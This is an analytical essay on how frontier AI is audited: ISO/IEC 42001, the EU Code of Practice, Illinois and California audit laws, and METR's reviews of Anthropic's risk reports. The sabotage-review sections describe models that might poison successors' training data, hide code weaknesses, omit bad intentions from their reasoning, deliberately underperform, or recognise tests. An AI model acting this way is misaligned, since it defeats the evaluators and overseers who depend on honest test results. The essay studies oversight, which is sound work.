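The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI, decide which risks it accepts, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certification body checks this and issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the certification bodies themselves, including their competence and impartiality.

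The standard covers testing, but only in general terms. One of its controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for using those methods. The organisation also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose a developer's procedure requires two quizzes about pathogens before each release. The certification auditor can check that staff ran both quizzes, recorded the scores and sent them to the right manager. If both quizzes became too easy for the models a year ago, a good auditor might ask why nobody has reviewed the procedure, but the developer could well keep its certificate.

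Audits can also lag behind model releases. Management-system certificates normally last three years, with a shorter visit each year, and a frontier developer may release several models between visits. Auditors also look only at samples of an organisation's work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This is reasonable evidence that the company runs its processes in an orderly way, but not evidence about the test results of any particular model.

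ISO and IEC are also working on a series about testing AI, numbered 42119, which includes work on red teaming, where testers attack a system as a malicious user would. General standards like these can set out how an organisation should plan and document its tests, but they are unlikely to specify how many attempts a model should get at a question about weapons. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act. Those standards concern high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than dangerous abilities in frontier models.

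### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Europe has no official standard containing such protocols, so the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign any of it.

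The Code sets stricter requirements for tests than any of the American laws. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that a score should reflect the model's ability and not a fault in the test, that it should hold outside the test, and that someone else should be able to obtain it again. An assessor could check reproducibility by repeating the test. The two kinds of validity require more judgement, but the developer must at least make an argument that an assessor can examine.

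When eliciting a model's capabilities, signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, and match the effort that realistic misusers could make. This is probably the closest any official document comes to a standard of effort. An assessor could report that a developer had tested with only basic prompts even though it expected attackers to retrain the model.

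"State of the art" is still a weak criterion, because it depends on what the assessor knows. An assessor might have considered the official ARC-AGI-3 harness out of date, but only if they knew about the two settings with which OpenAI tripled its score.

Signatories define their own levels of risk, which the Code calls tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. An assessor could therefore criticise a developer for an unmeasurable threshold such as "meaningful uplift", but not for a measurable one that was far too high.

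The Code also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test the model, with two main exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is realistic in such a small field, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. These evaluators measure the model and don't give an opinion on how the developer chose its own tests. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the rules, could examine that choice itself, and the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so.

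### The audit requirement in Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits for large AI developers. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main terms appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's engrossed text, which predates the signed act. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year.

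The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the law on safety frameworks. That section requires a framework to describe, among other things, the developer's approach to defining thresholds, reducing risks and using third parties, but it doesn't specify what the approach should be. The developer must also comply with its own framework, so it supplies most of the criteria for its own audit. The IAASB's presumption in favour of criteria that come from law is little help, because the law refers the auditor to the developer's own framework.

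The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They cover planning, evidence and independence, but not benchmarks or prompts. The law also doesn't specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

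In the biological weapons case, the auditor could confirm that the framework describes a threshold, that staff ran the promised tests, and that managers reviewed the results before release. But if the framework promised "appropriate" elicitation and the testers spent one afternoon on it, the auditor would have little basis to report a deviation.

Some of the law's definitions give auditors more to work with. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's thresholds, designed for harm to thousands of people, would also cover a model that might help someone kill 60. But the law doesn't give a probability, which a limit on risk also needs.

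The law also partly settles what to compare a model with. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk from a model's dangerous advice on the grounds that an earlier chatbot would have given the same advice.

The ban on misleading statements could be even more useful. It covers materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The audit covers the section containing the ban, so an auditor could ask whether a system card misled readers by omitting an alarming benchmark result. That would come close to an opinion on whether the published account was complete. Developers would probably argue for a narrower reading, and no court has yet considered the question.

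Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditors.

The auditor's report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define this term. Financial auditors in the United States usually judge a company's controls against a framework called COSO, but AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent.

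The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and sends the redacted copy to the state. The developer decides what to redact, within categories that include trade secrets and security, and must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The engrossed text gives the auditor no explicit right to dispute a redaction in public, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality. An auditor conducting a compulsory audit in Illinois could therefore have less freedom to publish than METR has under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

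The bill also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside auditors, although other Illinois whistleblower laws still apply. This omission is serious given the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

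Illinois may also accept federal rules in place of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must identify any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements, including for independent audits, are equivalent to or stricter than its own. If the federal government adopted a detailed standard for evaluations, developers could use it to meet Illinois's requirements.

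### California, New York and the White House Accord

California is regulating AI auditors before requiring any audits. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who can become an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That is accurate, but the assessments are optional, because the law explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations.

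Under SB 813, state-approved auditors supply most of the criteria. This could work well while nobody knows the best method, since several organisations could try different ones and report on them to the legislature each year. It would also allow a developer to choose whichever organisation had the easiest tests. The agency can limit this by rejecting weak methods, but it would then need its own view of what makes a method good enough. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

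A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. A thorough audit deserves to count as evidence, but a superficial one that met an early, undemanding standard might be treated much the same way.

The companion law deals with auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. They must sign their reports, avoid conflicts of interest, and not seek a job with the developer while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants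 who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the requirements, so large accounting firms may find it easier than small AI nonprofits to enter the market.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law largely tracks those of New York and California, which require published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but it adds an audit requirement. An outside assessor could compare a developer's conduct with the framework it publishes under New York's law, but the developer doesn't have to give an assessor access. The laws also differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

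Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also leaves open the central question of what the auditor should audit the company against. A company could hire an auditor to examine its security, its accounting for computing costs or its tests for biological weapons, and the public would learn very different things from each report.

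### Whether to audit before the standards exist

The order in which California has acted reflects an early dispute over AB 1405. A state senate committee heard testimony on the bill in July 2025, and Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary, gives both sides. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework for judging an auditor's quality. It warned that a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI.

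The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, so it has an interest in delay, but its point about standards is correct. People may take an auditor's place on a state registry as a sign of quality, even if the state's conditions for listing cover only paperwork and conflicts of interest. The committee accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document any claims about how well their methods work, then advanced the bill by 11 votes to 2. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, later supported AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures. Combining the bills partly answers the Chamber's objection, because SB 813 sets up a process for finding standards.

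Brundage and colleagues also want to start now, at the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels. The strongest evidence for starting now is assessors' own experience. Within a few months in 2026, METR went from doing a review that Anthropic could veto to having the right to challenge the company's redactions in public. Assessors and developers, not a standards body, worked out those terms through a series of awkward early reviews, and the next assessor can ask for the same terms.

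Waiting for a final standard is also risky for a state, because the standard could describe last year's models by the time it is published. NIST's comment period on AI 800-2 ended in March, and the document was still a draft in late November. If the task length that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as The Information reported, it grew about four and a half times in that period.

The same speed is an argument against requiring specific benchmarks by law. A law that named SWE-bench Verified as the required coding test in 2025 would have been outdated by February 2026, when OpenAI advised developers to stop using it. The recommended replacement turned out to be faulty too. Companies that had built their compliance work around the required benchmark would have had good reason to resist replacing it, and auditors trained to use it might have resisted as well.

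Early audits can also reassure people too much, as the Center for Democracy and Technology warned about New York City's narrow audits of hiring tools. An honest report would state the audit's limits, but a company's press release about the audit may not repeat them.

The history of financial auditing gives some support to each side. In 1933 and 1934 Congress effectively made independent audits compulsory for companies that sold shares to the American public. Accountants had some published guidance but no formally adopted auditing standards. In 1938 the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported about $19 million in assets that didn't exist, out of a total of about $87 million. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had relied on the company's paperwork for inventory held in warehouses, because normal practice did not require auditors to inspect it. The company's own treasurer became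 suspicious and exposed the fraud.

Within a year, the profession told auditors to observe stock counts and to confirm unpaid bills with the customers who owed the money. From 1941 the federal securities regulator required auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards, and the profession formally adopted a set of them in 1948. Practice did produce standards, as supporters of early AI audits expect, but it did so after a failure showed that investors had relied for years on audits that didn't check whether the goods existed.

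An AI auditor who accepts a developer's log of test runs without comparing it with records of computing use would repeat Price Waterhouse's mistake. That weakness is easy to correct now, before any scandal. But no one can count a model's abilities the way an accountant can count boxes in a warehouse. A missed biological weapon would also do far more harm than a loss on shares, so it is much less acceptable to improve by learning from failures.

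Developers will keep releasing new models in 2027 and 2028 even if audits are postponed, so the realistic alternative to a limited audit is usually the developer's own unaudited account. That favours starting now, provided the first rules cover things that won't go out of date quickly. Requirements to write the test plan in advance, keep every log and separate the questions used for tuning from those used in the final test should still make sense in ten years. Named benchmarks and token budgets belong in guidance that can be revised every few months.

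Under the current timetable, the first compulsory audits in Illinois can begin on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria for approving auditors, and a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois auditors will therefore have to find most of their methods elsewhere. The international network's guidance is an obvious candidate, because the Illinois law calls for developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. If a few large developers promise to follow that guidance, auditors could hold them to its rules on separate question sets and discarded settings without further legislation.

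## What outside reviews have found so far

No law yet requires an audit of a frontier developer, so the best evidence of what an outsider can establish comes from voluntary reviews. METR has done several at Anthropic. In October 2025 it worked mainly from documents and written answers, and a year later it spent eleven weeks examining internal data. In the review it completed in spring 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it.

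### A claim that rested on 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous work in many fields, including AI itself. Anthropic used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for the others. It argued that the overall risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even Anthropic's entry-level researchers.

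Anthropic couldn't support its conclusion about Opus 4.6 with test scores because most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated. METR explains in the updated version of its review that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

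The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or 49 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their average estimate could have been anywhere from near zero to near a half, which is too wide a range to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people enter any percentage.

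Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from the updated version because it expected a correction.

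Following up only the worrying answers can bias the result. Some of the other 11 employees may have had too high a threshold in mind, and Anthropic would not have found out because it didn't follow up with them. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated the follow-ups a minor issue. That seems lenient, since they affected almost a third of the responses.

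The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. Its title included ASL-4, the stricter safety level under consideration, and its introduction described staff's answers as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. METR was also sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own randomised trials with software developers.

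The sample of 16 was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 19 per cent of the time. A larger sample would have made this less likely, but it would not have fixed the lack of options below 50 per cent.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

METR judged Anthropic's main claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong that reasoning was. Agreement covers whether evidence from any source strongly supported the claim.

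METR also rated the severity of each issue. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. The table gives the ratings from the updated review.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
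|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now. | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low. | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |
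| If Anthropic becomes less confident in the first claim, its risk reports must become more comprehensive. | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could greatly speed up research without taking over all of it. For example, models might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would create risks in AI research before it created them in fields such as weapons or hacking. METR thought this was probably true but lacked the expertise to investigate.

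METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's risk report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

This is a reasonable way to estimate risk, but it makes the severity ratings easy to misread. METR rates a problem "critical" only if it leads METR to reject the conclusion, so even a very poorly supported claim can avoid that rating if METR has other grounds to believe it. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not provided enough. Readers who saw only that METR found no critical issues might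 assume that Anthropic had proved its case. METR's finding that the evidence was inadequate is more relevant to judging the evaluation process.

Some of the outside evidence also came too late for the release decision. Nobody can cite months of harmless public use before a model is released, or at any point if the model stays inside the company. METR began the official review on 6 March and sent both versions to Anthropic on 27 April. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that METR had evaluated in March.

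### Reviews of sabotage risk

Two earlier METR reviews covered the risk of sabotage, which Anthropic defines as a model taking harmful actions of its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data or hide weaknesses in code. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, but its reasons changed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had described nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and gave three general reasons to think it unlikely: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR read the unredacted risk report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including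 that nobody had trained the model to silently lower a relevant ability and that METR had enough access to get results comparable to the best seen inside the company.

In one answer to METR, Anthropic first wrote that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an assessor that accepted it without asking for details would have relied on a mistake.

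METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic used these estimates in arguing that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. For whistleblowing, METR had only Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a breach of its policy related to sabotage.

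The final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR still thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals almost instinctively, without mentioning them in its reasoning, and that it might recognise tests without giving any sign. METR worried less about these possibilities because the model's abilities were so limited.

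In its March 2026 review of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the company's alignment assessment, its tests for unwanted behaviour, could detect a problem. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that there might be more. METR considered several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, whereas in 2025 it had been reassured by limits to the model's capabilities.

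METR's access did not increase with every review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 risk report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. METR had taken on this review before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators. Sixteen days later it published a review of another section of the same risk report, with extensive internal data. The two reviews have almost the same title, so readers need to check the access statements to decide how much weight to give each one.

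None of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would help much with the hypothetical biological weapons case. The 2025 sabotage report explicitly excluded help for novices, and METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 risk report. In October SecureBio was reviewing the corresponding chapter of the August report. SecureBio has the relevant expertise, but it had Anthropic's lowest tier of access.

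### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

METR had warned in its spring review that AI could speed up research well before it replaced researchers, and it studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

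The material METR could examine included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents, according to a METR list that Mowshowitz quotes in a post about the results. METR had recommended in the spring that Anthropic report some of these measures because they could give earlier warning than a survey. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

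METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff involved held this view, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025 and estimated that they grew 1.9 times as fast afterward (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index had previously risen by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19.

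An estimate like this depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If the earlier rate had been about a third higher, the same recent progress would be an acceleration factor of only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny, and its alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

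The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval, because it shows how much the estimate changes with the method. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

Access to unreleased models also raised METR's estimate of acceleration. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

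METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, but considered this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working autonomously. METR had said in the spring that Anthropic's argument overlooked this kind of speed-up.

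In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model is spent on staff work and half on waiting for training runs, making the staff 12 times faster would speed up the whole cycle by a factor of only about 1.85.

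METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress in general, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress more than METR had allowed for. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

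Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted METR's report of about 100 pages, removing a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

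METR's readers, like investors relying on an audit, don't see the underlying evidence. But investors can look up the standards the auditor followed, and in the United States a regulator inspects a sample of the auditor's working papers. METR's readers have neither safeguard. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone outside Anthropic and METR examine the evidence.

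### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation is probably part of the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside the policy and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. METR's formal review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more cautious and assessed an earlier date, 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low at that point, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

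We can't tell from METR's estimate whether the pace had doubled, but the condition about automation is easier to assess. Automation only has to account plausibly for a substantial part of the change. If AI caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI on its own raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which easily meets the condition. The baseline is less clear, because METR's average for March 2024 to October 2025 may not match the earlier pace that Anthropic's policy uses for comparison.

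METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Brinsa reports that in the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers.

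Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97 was consistent with the public statement, but readers most needed to know that Anthropic might already have passed the threshold of 2. METR concluded that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An assessor with only the public version could not have discovered the discrepancy.

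Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its compliance with the policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had decided not to reveal exactly what was driving the speedup, because the information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy, according to ETV Bharat, which quotes him.

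Anthropic took a position five days later, declaring in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have contributed to this, but so may the need to inform investors about risks before selling shares. Anthropic and Cotra then agreed, though Anthropic based its conclusion on the progress it expected and Cotra on what METR had measured.

### What developers do with the findings

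It is harder to find out whether outside reviews lead developers to make their models safer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is a systematic attempt. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, they classified 211 as adverse, meaning test results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

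Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). They also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

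The study does not show that developers ignored 86 per cent of significant findings. A company might fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention, or announce a safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 cases, 77 would remain, or 43 per cent of all significant findings. Outsiders cannot reliably measure the true share, so it is difficult for an assessor to know whether its earlier work had any effect.

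Such a count could miss real responses like Anthropic's changes after METR's 2025 comments, because METR described those changes itself. The changes improved Anthropic's written argument and corrected an account of its training, but rewriting a risk report does not make the model any safer. An assessor that returns later should therefore check separately whether the developer corrected its claims and whether it reduced the risk.

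Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. Assessors could introduce some of these procedures themselves by asking for a written response to each significant finding within, say, 60 days, and publishing whether they received one. They would still need access to confirm that a problem had been fixed.

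### How close the reviews come to assurance

METR's work at Anthropic comes much closer to assuring particular claims than to assuring the whole evaluation process. The table compares what METR did each time.

| Review | Subject | METR's evidence | An important limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted risk report, checklist, written answers and one staff interview | METR could not directly verify the compute estimates |
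| March 2026 | Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | Unredacted risk report and other materials | The model may have recognised the tests |
| Spring 2026 | Automated R&D, Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal documents, correspondence and METR's own tests | METR saw only summaries of the survey follow-ups |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | The internal risk report alone | METR had no further internal evidence |
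| November 2026 | Automated R&D and the pace of AI progress | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | The public can't see most of the key evidence |

METR did the most thorough work in November. It made its own estimate, compared Anthropic's public account with the private one, and published a disagreement about a threshold. This comes close to checking whether a developer's statement leaves out something important, though only on this one subject. In the spring, by contrast, METR found that Anthropic's summaries generally matched what the company had sent it. All that material came from Anthropic, so the match showed the company was consistent but not that its account was complete.

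METR has also shown that an assessor can sometimes resolve doubts about testing effort before anyone agrees how much is enough. In 2025 it thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if testers used a very expensive harness, perhaps one that chose the most common answer from 1,000 attempts. It rated this a minor issue because even a model with that ability would be far from dangerous. The same reasoning works whenever a model is well below a threshold, but near the threshold a little more effort could change the conclusion, so the assessor would need a rule for when testers may stop.

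METR's three dimensions are sensible but too loose to serve as criteria for a formal opinion. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether Anthropic's selective follow-ups were a minor or a significant issue. METR does explain each rating, so readers who disagree can at least see its reasoning. It would be useful to have two teams rate the same risk report separately and publish how often they agreed.

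Covering more of the process in this depth would take many more people. METR spent about 28 person-weeks (two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks), mostly on one question at one developer. Eight questions of similar difficulty would take more than four person-years. To finish all eight in the same eleven weeks, an assessor would need about 20 people, including specialists in biology and cybersecurity. The assessor would probably have to start again when the developer trained its next model.
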